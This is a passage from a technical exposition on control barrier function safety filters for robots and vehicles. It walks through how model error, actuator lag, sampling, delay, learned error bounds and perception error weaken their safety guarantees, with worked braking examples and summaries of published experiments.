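| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.4 m | 0.4 m | 4.7 m |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.8 m | −1.3 m | 2.2 m |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | −7.0 m | 0.8 m | 4.3 m |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | −5.6 m | −1.0 m | 2.2 m |
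| 1.0 | 0.25 | −7.6 m | −0.9 m | 3.1 m |

Five of the nine settings kept the required gap in all their runs. The settings (4, 0) and (0.8, 0.25) produced almost the same driving, but the second setting's guarantee is nearly 30 times stronger, which is a good reason to prefer the tunable version.

The guarantees themselves are weak, however, and none of the nine rules out a collision. A minimum of −40.5 m allows the truck to hit a stationary vehicle at more than 20 m/s, and that was with the most cautious setting, which kept the truck an extra 25 m back. Even the guarantee of −4.4 m allows a collision with a stationary vehicle at about 2 m/s, because the required gap at standstill is only 2 m. The truck did far better than the theory promised, presumably because the theory assumes the worst disturbance at every moment, whereas the real error was large only for a short time. The engineers therefore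 used the theory to decide what kind of term to add, and track tests to find out which settings were safe. Three runs of one braking manoeuvre are limited evidence that those settings are safe, and the figure of 4.5 m/s² came from runs of the same truck without the trailer it would normally pull.

### When the model leaves out part of the state

Calling the truck's error a disturbance is convenient but not quite right. A gust of wind does not depend on what the controller does. The truck's error did, because it came from the brakes' slow response to commands. *Control Barrier Functions With Unmodeled Dynamics Using Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2021) makes this distinction for actuators, the motors, brakes and valves that carry out commands. The simplest case is a first-order lag, in which the braking actually delivered, b, moves towards the command u at a rate proportional to the difference:

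db/dt = (u − b)/T,

where T is the time constant. If the command jumps from 0 to 8 m/s², the error is at first the full 8 m/s² and then fades away. If the command stays constant, the error disappears altogether.

A measured bound on such an error therefore holds only while the commands change no more abruptly than they did during the measurements. Tightening the filter to cover the error makes its corrections larger, which can increase that error. The paper assumes that the missing dynamics belong to a known set and looks for commands that are safe for every member of the set.

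Lag also changes which derivative the barrier condition should be about. In the car's formula for dh/dt, the delivered braking b now takes the place of the command u:

dh/dt = −v(1 − b/a).

The command does not appear in dh/dt, as it did not for h = d, so the filter can influence only how dh/dt changes. The relative degree is the number of times h must be differentiated before the command appears. It is one for the nominal model and two for the real car. The designer could see the problem in the equations when h = d, but cannot see it here because the nominal model omits b.

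If the brakes are quick, the damage is limited. With T = 0.1 s, a full stop from 20 m/s takes almost 27 m instead of 25, so a designer could cover the lag with a 2 m margin. Other missing parts of the state are harder to cover:

- **Flexible parts.** A robot arm may bend. If its motors stop dead while the tip is moving at 1 m/s, and the arm naturally swings twice a second, the tip overshoots by about 8 cm and then swings back and forth. A model with a rigid arm has the tip standing still.
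- **Shifting loads.** The liquid in a half-full tanker keeps moving after the driver brakes, and pushes the vehicle forward a moment later. The push depends on the braking of the last few seconds. Someone who brakes repeatedly in time with the sloshing can build up a force much larger than any that appeared in gentle test drives.
- **Contact.** A gripper that touches a table a centimetre earlier than expected goes from no outside force to a large one within milliseconds. Equations for free movement have no term for the table, and a bound big enough to cover it may exceed everything the motors can deliver.

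In principle, a large enough δ covers all three, but the bound would have to hold for every sequence of commands the policy and filter might produce. The plant would also need enough spare control authority to counter a disturbance that large, and the car already had too little for rain.

### Proofs that use a simplified model on purpose

Engineers also deliberately leave out parts of the state, because a full model of a walking robot is too complicated for most methods of finding h. They design the barrier for a simple model and rely on a second controller to make the robot behave like that model.

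Molnar, Cosner and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems*, do this with velocities. The barrier h depends only on the robot's position. The filter pretends that the robot can take on any velocity instantly and computes a safe one. A tracking controller then drives the joints, wheels or rotors so that the real velocity approaches the safe velocity. Suppose that the velocity error shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt). The error disturbs the barrier condition, so that

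dh/dt ≥ −αh − Ee^(−λt),

where E is the largest effect that the initial error can have on dh/dt. Solving the worst case shows that h stays at zero or above if two things hold: λ > α, and h(0) ≥ E/(λ − α). The first condition means that the robot must correct its velocity faster than the filter lets it approach the edge. The second means that it needs some room at the start. With λ = 5 and α = 1 per second, a robot heading for an obstacle 1 m/s too fast must be at least 25 cm away from it when the clock starts.

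Molnar and colleagues call the method model-free because the filter doesn't need the full equations, though they acknowledge that the tracking controller may well need them. They tested the method on a simulated Segway, a real drone and a real four-legged robot, but a smaller simulation in the paper is more informative about failure. In it, a point controlled by its acceleration has to pass two obstacles. It passes safely when α is 0.1 or 0.2 but enters the forbidden region when α is 0.5 or 1.

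The tracking controller's gain of K = 1 per second is greater than α = 0.5, but the velocity error doesn't shrink in the way the theorem assumes. This simple controller reacts only to the present error and doesn't anticipate that the safe velocity changes as the point moves. For a head-on approach to a flat wall, the distance x obeys d²x/dt² + K dx/dt + Kαx = 0, whose solutions overshoot zero when α is greater than K/4. With K = 1 the limit is 0.25, which lies between the values that worked and the values that failed. The proof on the simple model failed to carry over because the tracking controller didn't satisfy one of its premises, even though there was no wind and the plant was fully known.

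Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026), in *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety*, give conditions for ignoring fast parts of a plant, such as the currents in its motors. They require the barrier condition to hold in the simple model with a margin η to spare:

dh/dt ≥ −αh + η.

The method also requires the ignored part to settle exponentially towards an equilibrium whenever the rest of the plant is held fixed. If the ignored part settles fast enough, the method gives a new barrier for the complete system, built from h and a measure of how far the ignored part is from its equilibrium. The new safe set is smaller than the old one because it excludes states in which the robot's position is safe but its motor currents are far from equilibrium. The faster the ignored part settles, the larger the new safe set.

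The researchers tested this on a simulated arm with two joints, five round obstacles and limits on the joint angles. The filter's model assumed that the motor currents adjust instantly. Across ten runs, the researchers varied the motors' inductance, which sets how slowly the currents respond, giving time constants from about 2 to 58 milliseconds. The arm stayed safe with the faster motors, but with the slower ones a lag of a few hundredths of a second was enough to make it break its constraints, despite the margin η. The theorem is useful for motor currents, which settle quickly by themselves, but not for sloshing liquid or a slowly swinging arm, which don't.

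*Lifting Safety Through Reduced-Order Model Architectures* (de Sa and Ames, 2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a safety proof to carry over from a simple model to the full plant, for safe sets of limited extent. The paper treats the simple model as a surface within the space of all states of the full plant. The safe set on that surface extends to a safe region of full states, from which the plant also settles back onto the surface, exactly when the safe set is asymptotically stable. This means that a plant that starts close to the set stays close and eventually returns to it, though it need not return at any minimum speed. The result proves only that a safe region exists, and the region may be very small. The paper also derives topological obstructions, which rule out tracking certain safe simple models on some mechanical systems, and uses them to guide the design of a satellite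 controller.

*Safety-Critical Controller Synthesis with Reduced-Order Models* (2024) connects the models with simulation functions, which bound how far the full model can deviate from the simple one. In all this work, the final guarantee applies to the full model, so it would not cover a real robot with a loose joint that neither model includes.

### What happens between samples

A digital filter holds each command until it next reads the state. In *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024), Brunke, Zhou and colleagues stress that the filter checks the command only for the state at the time of the reading. The plant's state keeps changing while the command is held, so the command may become unsafe before the next reading.

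They show the effect with a palm-sized quadrotor that a filter was supposed to keep off the floor. The quadrotor could only move up and down. With height z in metres and vertical speed w in metres per second, the barrier was

h = 1 − 1.31(z − 1.125)² − 4w².

This allows heights from about 0.25 to 2 m, with lower speeds near the ends of that range. Thrust changes w, so its immediate effect on h is proportional to w. When the quadrotor hovers, w is zero, so thrust has no immediate effect on h. Every command then satisfies the barrier condition, so the filter lets them all through.

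The policy commanded 5% less thrust than the quadrotor needed to hover. A continuous filter would make this harmless by taking over as soon as the quadrotor started to sink, but the real filter ran about six times a second. If it passes the command on at the lowest permitted height, then by the next reading the quadrotor is sinking at 8 cm/s and has left the safe set. Thrust still has little effect on dh/dt at such low speeds, so the filter may need a very large correction to satisfy the inequality. The quadrotor then slows or rises, the filter stops correcting, and the cycle repeats.

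Engineers call this rapid switching chattering. In the experiment, the filter's corrections jumped between −14% and +37% of the quadrotor's weight, and the quadrotor left the safe set. A faster computer might not have prevented this, because in a related simulation the filter ran 1,000 times a second and the system still chattered and eventually left the safe set.

Brunke and colleagues then tested three repairs on the quadrotor:

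- They added a penalty that pulls the command towards a simple backup controller, in this case one that hovers, wherever commands have little effect on h. Slight chattering remained, with corrections between −0.2% and +2% of the weight, and the quadrotor stayed in the safe set.
- They rotated the oval safe set by 30 degrees, so that the quadrotor passed through the troublesome states early on, where the policy was harmless. There was no chattering and no violation. A rotated h is not automatically a valid barrier, though, so someone has to check it again.
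- They replaced the oval with a smaller region bounded by five straight lines, for which thrust always has an effect. The chattering stopped. The quadrotor briefly left the smaller region but stayed within the original oval, and the researchers suggest model error or the slow sampling as the cause. This repair gave up a large part of the original safe set.

The experiments show that a filter can fail simply because it runs on a computer, even on a plant with two state variables and a well-known model. One experiment per repair is too few to establish how reliable each repair is.

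In a later paper, *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions*, Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2024) point out that designers rarely check for such states. They cite a proof that every bounded safe set described by a single smooth h contains at least one, because h has a highest point inside the set, where its gradient is zero. The state at the highest point is harmless, but similar states on the edge of the set are not. Brunke et al. propose using several barriers at once, chosen so that the filter remains active.

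They also treat the effect of sampling as a disturbance, which brings back input-to-state safety. Suppose the engineer designs the filter to keep h at or above a margin m instead of zero. With the linear form of the condition, the plant then stays in the original safe set as long as its state moves between readings by no more than

αm/(LM),

where L measures how sharply the controller's command changes with the state, and M is the largest effect of a unit of command on h. A nervous controller, with a large L, needs faster sampling or a wider margin. Yang and colleagues' formula for the dip between steps covered only a point whose command is its velocity, while this one covers any plant in which the command enters linearly. But it assumes that L is finite, and a chattering filter comes close to violating that.

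Chattering can also make the model less accurate. Engineers often estimate a model and its error bound from test runs with fairly smooth commands. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) notes that both may be inaccurate for the rapid changes that a chattering filter produces. A model that was accurate enough for the policy may therefore be too inaccurate once the filter intervenes.

### Delay

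Even a filter that ran continuously would act late, because sensing, computing, sending the command and building up brake pressure all take time. If the delay totals 0.1 s, the car covers 2 m at 20 m/s before the brakes engage. When the filter commands full braking at the certified edge, 25 m from the wall, the car only begins to slow at 23 m. On a dry road the square of its speed at the wall is 400 − 2 × 8 × 23 = 32, so despite the safety proof it hits the wall at about 5.7 m/s (20 km/h).

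The standard repair is to use the nominal model and the commands already sent to predict the car's state when the next command takes effect, and to apply the barrier condition to that predicted state. For a car that has been coasting, the predicted distance is d − 0.1v, so the corrected barrier is d − 0.1v − v²/16. At 20 m/s, its edge lies at the correct distance of 27 m from the wall.

*Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021) proves that this works for general plants under two conditions. The commands already on their way at the start must keep the plant safe until the first new one arrives, and the prediction must be exact. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the controller sends a slightly wrong command, which has the same effect as adding a disturbance to the right one. Input-to-state safety then applies, and the plant stays in a somewhat larger set.

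A delayed controller reacts late and then overreacts, so it may command more than the actuators can deliver. To address this, Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, combine prediction with limits on the command and derive a formula for when the two are compatible. They also develop a version that tolerates prediction errors, such as those from an uncertain delay, and demonstrate the method on an adaptive cruise control example.

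Prediction also needs a good estimate of the delay. If the designer corrects for 0.1 s and the real delay is 0.2 s, the filter orders full braking at 27 m and the car covers 4 m before it starts to slow. The car is then 23 m from the wall and hits it at 5.7 m/s, the same speed as without the correction.

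## Can data close the gap between model and machine?

A robust safety filter needs a bound on the model error. Alan and colleagues got theirs from test drives of the truck. But engineers can measure the error only at a finite number of states, and to bound it anywhere else they have to assume something about how it varies. Data therefore let engineers replace the premise that the equations are right with a weaker premise, which may be easier to believe.

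### Filling in between measurements

The warehouse robot's wheels slip near the painted line. An engineer measures the slip every 10 cm along the robot's path and never finds more than 4 cm/s. Suppose the slip changes by at most 20 cm/s per metre, a limit called a Lipschitz constant. No point on the path is more than 5 cm from a measurement, so the slip is at most 4 + 20 × 0.05 = 5 cm/s everywhere. With α = 2 per second, the robot crosses the line by at most 2.5 cm. A patch of oil 2 cm wide between two measurements would make the slip change faster than that limit, and the 2.5 cm bound would no longer hold.

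A Gaussian process is a more flexible way to fill the gaps. It gives a best estimate of the error at every state, with a standard deviation that grows with distance from the data. Suppose that before measuring anything, the engineer expects the slip to have a standard deviation of 10 cm/s and to vary over distances of about a metre. After one exact measurement, a common choice of Gaussian process gives a standard deviation of 10√(1 − e^(−r²)) cm/s at a distance of r metres. That is 1 cm/s at 10 cm, 8 cm/s at 1 m, and almost 10 cm/s at 3 m. The filter allows for any slip within β standard deviations of the estimate, so the robot can go closer to the line in places where the engineer has taken measurements.

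With a suitable β, the true error lies within this range at every state at once, with a probability such as 95%. The randomness comes from measurement noise. But *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2024) points out that such methods assume a bound on the error's RKHS norm, which measures how large and how wiggly the error is relative to the chosen Gaussian process. β depends on the assumed bound, and no finite set of measurements can confirm that bound. The oil patch is as much of a problem here.

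Sangeerth and colleagues' own method bounds the gap between a nominal model and a detailed simulator, and it works much like the first calculation for the warehouse robot:

1. Choose sample states so that every state lies within a distance ε of one of them.
2. From each sample, run the model and the simulator for one time step under every available command, and record how far apart they end up.
3. Take a formula with adjustable coefficients, such as a polynomial, and fit it so that it lies above all the recorded gaps but is otherwise as low as possible.
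4. Add Lε to cover the states between the samples. Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the gap plus that of the formula.

The result is a function γ(x, u) that bounds the gap for each state x and command u. The controller can then be cautious only where the model is poor. If the formula in step 3 has the wrong shape, the bound may be much too wide, so *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) replaces the formula with a neural network.

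Sangeerth and colleagues claim "100% correctness guarantees" for the 2024 method. These guarantees require the right value of L, which is estimated from data. The steepest slope between two samples is never more than the true L, so a naive estimate can be too low to guarantee safety. Better estimators extrapolate from the observed slopes, but they can't rule out a steeper slope elsewhere. Also, γ covers only the gap between the model and the simulator, and Sangeerth and colleagues assume the simulator is close to reality.

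In one test, a motor had to hold a simulated pendulum within a small range of angles and speeds. A controller designed with the nominal model alone left the range, while one designed with γ stayed inside. But the two runs started from different states, and the researchers say that a start inside both safe regions would have shown no difference. So γ helped in this test by shrinking the safe region to exclude some starting states that were wrongly classed as safe under the nominal model.

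The 2024 method also assumes that the simulator is deterministic. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) returned to a small wheeled robot in the simulator Gazebo, where runs vary randomly. With the earlier controller, the robot hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same start. Their new method runs the simulator 1,000 times for each sampled state and command, and bounds the gap between the model and the average result. With the new controller, the robot had no collisions in 1,000 runs, and they state a guarantee of 95.95%.

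That percentage applies only to the expected trajectory, the average over many runs. If a robot veers into the left wall of a corridor half the time and into the right wall the other half, its average path runs safely down the middle. The proof also bounds the risk of a misleading average for only one state and command at a time, but a trajectory passes through many. The published γ allows a position error of about 11 cm in a step of 0.01 s, during which the robot moves at most 1 cm. No controller could avoid obstacles if errors that large always pushed the robot toward them. I therefore trust the 1,000 clean runs more than the percentage.

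### Random samples instead of smoothness

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) bound a model's error without assuming smoothness. They measure the error on a real robot at N randomly chosen states and commands, and use the largest error they find as the bound.

To see why this works, let L be the error level that a random pick exceeds with probability ε. The bound is below L only if all N samples are, which has probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. For N = 600 and ε = 0.005, that probability is 0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So with 95% confidence, the bound covers at least 99.5% of random picks. This type of reasoning is called the scenario approach.

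Akella and colleagues took 600 samples for small wheeled robots on the Robotarium, a shared test bed at Georgia Tech. They took 100 for a four-legged robot, which lowers the coverage to 97%. They then simulated both robots with random errors up to the bound and looked for controllers that succeeded in at least 99% of simulated runs, again with 95% confidence. The real wheeled robots succeeded in all 40 further test runs, and the real four-legged robot succeeded in all 10. By the same formula, these results show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 7% for the wheeled robots and below about 26% for the four-legged one.

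The simulation draws a new random error at every step, and such errors largely cancel out, but the errors from a wheel that always pulls to the left accumulate. If each step adds a random error of 1 mm in either direction, the total after 100 steps is typically about 1 cm, while a constant error of 1 mm adds up to 10 cm. A controller can therefore pass the simulated test and still fail on a robot whose error never exceeds the measured bound.

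### Learning the error during operation

Adaptive barrier functions update the model while the plant is running. Suppose the braking car is on a downhill slope that adds an unknown constant θ to its acceleration, somewhere between 0 and 1 m/s². At first the filter must assume that θ is 1 m/s², which leaves 7 m/s² of braking. At 20 m/s, the edge of the safe set is then 28.6 m from the wall. Whenever the car brakes, the controller can compare the deceleration it commanded with the deceleration it got. Once it has established that θ is at most 0.4 m/s², the edge moves to 26.3 m.

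These methods generally assume that the model error has the form Y(x)θ, where Y is a known matrix of functions and θ is a list of unknown constants. If the error does have this form and θ stays within the range the filter allows for, the guarantee holds with certainty.

The wet road is an exception to this pattern. When the controller commands braking at 3 m/s², the car slows at 3 m/s² on both wet and dry roads, because tyres on the wet road lose grip only above 5 m/s². Data from a thousand gentle stops would not reveal that limit, which would show up only in an emergency.

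Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, drop the fixed form and let a neural network learn the model error during operation. Such a learned correction to a nominal model is known as a residual model. In their simulations, three programs run side by side:

- One retrains the network on recent data, about twice a second.
- One compares the network's predictions with measurements it has not trained on and calculates an error margin, 10 times a second.
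- The safety filter adds the predicted error to the nominal model and allows for the worst case within the margin, 100 times a second.

The margin comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with any predictor. In its basic form, the method sorts the last 99 prediction errors from smallest to largest. If the next error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, there is a 90% chance that it is no larger than the 90th in the list. This requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. On a flying drone the order matters, because the wind changes and each error resembles the one before. Pan and colleagues therefore give recent errors more weight. Weighting limits how far the probability can fall below 90% but doesn't restore the exact guarantee, and the remaining shortfall depends on how fast the errors are changing.

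Another difficulty is that nobody can observe the model error directly. The simplest solution is to estimate it from the change between successive states, which makes the margin only approximate. Pan and colleagues also prove a theorem that doesn't need this approximation. Suppose the predicted state is within q of the true state with probability at least 1 − p/2. Then, with probability at least 1 − p, the learned model error differs from the true one by at most

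(L₁l₁ + L₂l₂)/2 + (L₂ + 2)q.

Here L₁ and L₂ limit how steeply the true and the learned model error change with the state, while l₁ and l₂ limit how fast the true and the predicted state change with time. The engineer can enforce L₂ when designing the network but has to assume L₁. The theorem bounds the error only at a single moment, although Pan and colleagues speak of safety at all times. A small risk at each moment can add up to a large one over a long flight.

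They tested both versions on a simulated robot whose intended path, a circle, lies entirely inside a forbidden sphere. An unknown force pulls the robot towards the centre, pushes it away, or alternates between the two. These are averages over ten trials for the networks that learned during the run, compared with other filters:

| Filter | Time inside the sphere, steady pull | Time inside, alternating force | Distance from the sphere, steady pull | Distance, alternating force |
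|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust barrier | 0% | 0% | 1.61 m | 1.59 m |
| Adaptive barrier, tuned and told the form of the force | 0% | 42.5% | 0.10 m | 0.28 m |
| Adaptive barrier, not told the form | 91.8% | 46.7% | 0.04 m | 0.11 m |
| Neural barrier, approximate margin | 0% | 0% | 0.16 m | 0.36 m |
| Neural barrier, margin from the theorem | 0% | 0% | 1.10 m | 2.62 m |

The adaptive barrier worked when its assumption of a constant θ held and failed when θ varied. The neural barrier with the approximate margin was safe and efficient. But with the margin from the theorem, the robot stayed further from the sphere under the alternating force than with the plain robust barrier, so in that case learning brought no gain in efficiency.

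The approximate version kept the robot out of the sphere in every trial in the table, but that isn't evidence for its guarantee. Pan and colleagues set the margin to cover the true error only 60% of the time, because a wider one made the robot too cautious at the start. In these trials the true error lay outside the margin more than a third of the time, so the robot must have had some slack that the theory doesn't account for.

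### Training without accidents

A learned model needs data, and collecting it can be dangerous. Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, ask whether a policy can learn a task without breaking a safety rule even during training. They start with a safe policy that earns hardly any reward, and they have no equations for the plant.

They rely on a calibrated model, which predicts a set of possible next states that always contains the true one. The certificate must satisfy h ≥ 0 at every state in that set whenever h ≥ 0 at the current state. If the model really is calibrated, the certified policy never leaves the safe set. Training repeats four steps:

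1. Collect data with a noisy version of the current policy. If none of its proposed commands is certain to stay in the safe set, use the certified policy's command instead.
2. Retrain the model on all the data so far.
3. Search for states where the certificate fails, train h to correct them, and reward it for covering a larger region.
4. Train the policy to earn more reward while still satisfying the certificate.

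As the data accumulate, the predicted sets shrink. More states then pass the test, so the policy can explore further.

Luo and Ma tried this on four simulated tasks with two to four state variables. The first was to keep a pendulum upright. The others were to hold it at the largest angle at which it can still balance, to move a cart as far as possible without tipping its pole by more than 11 degrees, and to swing the pole as widely as possible without reaching the horizontal. In the last three, the best rewards lie close to the safety limit. Over four training runs per task, their algorithm had no violations. The comparison methods had at least 80 unsafe trials even on the simple pendulum, and several hundred on harder tasks.

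However, the count of zero excludes some preparation. The initial safe policy came from ordinary reinforcement learning without a safety certificate. For the two cart tasks, the researchers also trained the first model on 500 safe trajectories.

The "calibrated" model is a heuristic too. It consists of five networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights, and their five predictions make up the set of possible next states. If all five make the same mistake, h can certify a dangerous state as safe. Luo and Ma say they don't offer an end-to-end formal guarantee, and they call calibration an open problem when new data differ from old. Their experiments are good evidence that the method works on small systems, but the method doesn't prove that any of them is safe.

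The methods compare as follows, where "certain" always means certain if the assumption holds:

| Method | What engineers must assume about the unknown part | What the claim is |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz gap function | The gap changes no more steeply than L, and the simulator is deterministic and matches the plant | Certain |
| Gap function for random simulators | Limits on the steepness and variance of the simulator's results, and a simulator that matches the plant | A probability for the average trajectory, with a proof that treats one state and command at a time |
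| Gaussian process | A known bound on the error's RKHS norm, and well-behaved measurement noise | A probability per run, because one bound covers all states |
| Scenario bound | Future states and commands come from the sampled distribution | A probability per step |
| Adaptive barrier | Known functions multiplied by unknown constants within a known range | Certain |
| Learned residual with conformal margin | Recent errors resemble the next one, and for the theorem also known limits on steepness | A probability per step |
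| Calibrated learned model | The true next state is always in the predicted set | Certain, but the five-network version only approximates the assumption |

### The controller chooses the states

A scenario bound covers future errors only if the plant keeps visiting states like the sampled ones, but the controller determines where the plant goes. Suppose 1 in 200 spots on the warehouse floor is slippery, and all the slippery spots lie in a strip beside the painted line. A bound that covers 99.5% of random spots may leave out the whole strip. If the fastest route runs along the strip, a policy that has learned to be fast will take that route and encounter the uncovered error at every step.

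A mild change in distribution weakens the guarantee only mildly. If the controller visits every group of states and commands at most k times as often as the sampling did, errors exceed the bound at most k times as often. With ε = 0.5% and k = 20, errors could exceed the bound on up to 10% of steps. For the slippery strip, k is 200, so the limit is 100% and the guarantee no longer rules anything out.

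Akella and colleagues sent their robots to random places and gave them random commands, whereas a working controller repeats certain manoeuvres. A safety filter also changes which states the plant visits. If the policy keeps steering towards the edge of the safe set, the filter holds the plant near that edge, where random samples may be rare.

Collecting data while the controller runs reduces the problem. The neural barrier calculates its margin from the robot's own recent motion, and Luo and Ma gather new data after each policy update. But the data always predate the latest change. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, the margin covered the true error less often than intended until the robot had collected about 10 seconds of data.

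Optimisation can make matters worse even if the plant doesn't change, because it favours options that the model's errors make look better than they are. Suppose 100 routes past an obstacle all have a true clearance of 20 cm, and the model's prediction for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 4 cm. The route that looks best will have a predicted clearance of about 30 cm, an error more than twice the typical size. If the rule requires 25 cm, none of the routes is acceptable, but about 11 seem to be, and the optimiser picks one of those.

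Researchers have seen optimization exploit errors in both learned models and simulators. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, found that policies trained inside a learned model tend to exploit regions where the model had too little data. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories of simulated evolution, in which designs compete and the best ones reproduce with variations. In one, swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very fast because numerical errors in the simulator gave them extra energy.

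These results show that optimisers exploit errors that earn them reward, but not that a policy behind a safety filter will learn to get past it. To do so, the policy would have to exploit errors in the filter's model or error bound, which it never encounters if it trains in that same model. Even then, it can come to prefer a route on which the real plant behaves worse than the model predicts, as in the 100-route example. Training on the real plant or in a more detailed simulator is riskier, because reinforcement learning will strengthen any behaviour that gets past the filter and earns more reward, unless penalties for violations outweigh the gain.

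The controller that had 44 collisions in Gazebo came from a fixed design procedure and ran into noise that its designers had left out, so those collisions aren't an example of such exploitation. Luo and Ma's experiments are more relevant. Their policies were trained to seek rewards near the safety limit, with a certificate based on an imperfect learned model, and did not break the limit in any of the 12 runs on those three tasks. This is mildly reassuring for small systems with frequent model updates, but it offers little reassurance about a humanoid robot because, as Luo and Ma observed, accurate and calibrated models are harder to learn when there are more state variables.

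A worst-case bound avoids the problem. If the error is at most δ at every state and under every command, the filter's guarantee again holds for any policy. The Lipschitz and Gaussian-process bounds are worst-case bounds when their assumptions hold. A 95% Gaussian-process bound has a 5% chance of being wrong because of unlucky measurements, but if it is right, it holds for every state and command. A policy therefore can't make the bound more likely to fail by choosing particular commands, whereas it can steer the system into the 0.5% of cases that a scenario bound leaves uncovered.

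The two kinds of bound differ less in practice, because the constants in a worst-case bound often come from samples too. An engineer who estimates L from random spots on the warehouse floor may miss the slippery strip, just as the samples for the scenario bound did.

The braking car has the same problem, since ordinary driving in the rain rarely includes the full braking that the filter commands in an emergency. The engineer would learn more about the model's error under full braking from a few full stops on an empty wet road.

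## What if the sensors or the perception system are wrong?

So far, the filter has had the car's true distance and speed. In practice it works from an estimate, and the difference between the true state and the estimate is the perception error. In this example, the car is back on a dry road with brakes that respond at once, but its camera overstates the distance to the wall by 2 m. At 20 m/s, the filter commands full braking when the camera's reading reaches 25 m, but by then the wall is 23 m away. The car hits it at about 5.7 m/s, the same speed as with a delay of 0.1 s.

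A log of the run would contain no violation before the crash. Because the camera's error is constant, the estimated distance shrinks exactly as the nominal model predicts. The theorem therefore holds for the estimated state, and the h that the filter calculates never drops below zero. The car would stop in time if it were at its estimated position, which is 2 m behind its real one.

### A barrier condition for uncertain states

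In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) assume that the engineer knows a bound ε on the perception error. The true state x then lies within ε of the estimate x̂, and a safe command has to satisfy the barrier condition at every state in that region. Checking every state in real time is hard, so they derive a stricter condition that the filter can check at x̂ alone.

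1. Define c(x, u) = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u + αh(x). The theorem needs c(x, u) ≥ 0 at the true state, but the filter can only calculate c(x̂, u).
2. Let L_f, L_g and L_h be Lipschitz constants for ∇h·f, ∇h·g and αh. They limit how steeply each quantity changes with the state.
3. Moving from x̂ to x changes the first term of c by at most εL_f, the second by at most εL_g‖u‖ and the third by at most εL_h.
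4. Hence c(x, u) ≥ c(x̂, u) − ε(L_f + L_h + L_g‖u‖).

The filter therefore enforces

∇h(x̂)·f(x̂) + ∇h(x̂)·g(x̂)u − ε(L_f + L_h + L_g‖u‖) ≥ −αh(x̂).

If, for every estimate that can arise in the safe set, some command satisfies this inequality, then h is a measurement-robust control barrier function. When ε = 0, the inequality reduces to the ordinary barrier condition. Because the inequality now includes the size of the command, the filter's optimisation problem is slightly harder, but it is still convex and fast to solve.

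If only the distance can be wrong, the car brakes as though the wall were 2 m closer, as a sensible driver would. An error in speed involves all three constants. Suppose the camera measures distance exactly but may misjudge speed by 1 m/s. For speeds up to 24 m/s and α = 1, the constants are L_f = 1, L_g = 1/8 and L_h = 3. At an estimated 20 m/s and 35 m from the wall, the ordinary rule requires braking at 4 m/s², and the robust rule requires 5.9 m/s². The worst case actually possible is a true speed of 21 m/s, which requires only 5.2 m/s². The robust rule adds the other 0.7 m/s² because it uses one set of constants for all speeds.

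### When no command is cautious enough

A stronger command has two effects on the robust condition. Each unit of it can raise the calculated dh/dt by ‖∇h·g‖, but it also raises the penalty by εL_g, because the filter is less sure what the command will do. If the penalty grows at least as fast as the benefit, pushing harder doesn't help, and the plant's own drift has to satisfy the condition unaided. With unlimited commands, Dean and colleagues show that the condition can be met at an estimated state if

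ε < max( ‖∇h·g‖/L_g , (∇h·f + αh)/(L_f + L_h) ).

In terms of the true state, the tolerable error is half as large, because the estimate may be off by ε and the filter must allow for another ε around the estimate.

The car has this problem at low speed. Suppose it is 4 m from the wall and approaching at an estimated 1 m/s, and the speed may again be wrong by 1 m/s. The car might be standing still, in which case braking would have no effect on h. The benefit and the penalty of braking therefore cancel exactly in the condition, and the remaining terms don't satisfy it, so no command can. Yet even at 2 m/s, its highest possible speed, the car could stop in 25 cm. The difficulty comes from the Lipschitz constants, which have to cover speeds up to 24 m/s.

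Brunke and colleagues showed earlier that commands can lose their effect on h at certain states. Perception error makes these problem regions larger. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada note in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) that some systems have a control barrier function but no measurement-robust one.

Limited brakes can also make the robust rule impossible to satisfy. If the camera reads 25 m at 20 m/s and may be wrong by 2 m, the rule with α = 1 requires braking at 8.8 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only 8 m/s². Dean and colleagues suggest the usual remedy of letting the optimiser violate the inequality with a large penalty, which gives up the guarantee.

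### The Segway experiment

Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway that had to keep its tilt within limits. A virtual camera filmed it, and a regression model trained on 800 labelled images estimated its position and tilt. The Segway left the safe set with the ordinary filter but stayed inside with the robust filter, which was set to an error bound of ε = 0.2. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the bound that the theorem assumes. The researchers also estimated the Lipschitz constants from sampled slopes, which can give values that are too low.

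The first test on a real machine came a year later, when Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, drove a Segway forwards at its top speed of 1 m/s and required it to stay within 2 m of its starting point. A Segway is hard to stop because it must first lean back, which requires its wheels to roll further forward. The researchers therefore built the barrier from an evasive manoeuvre, using a backup controller that balances the Segway upright. At each step, the filter simulated one second of this controller and checked that the simulated Segway stayed within the 2 m limit.

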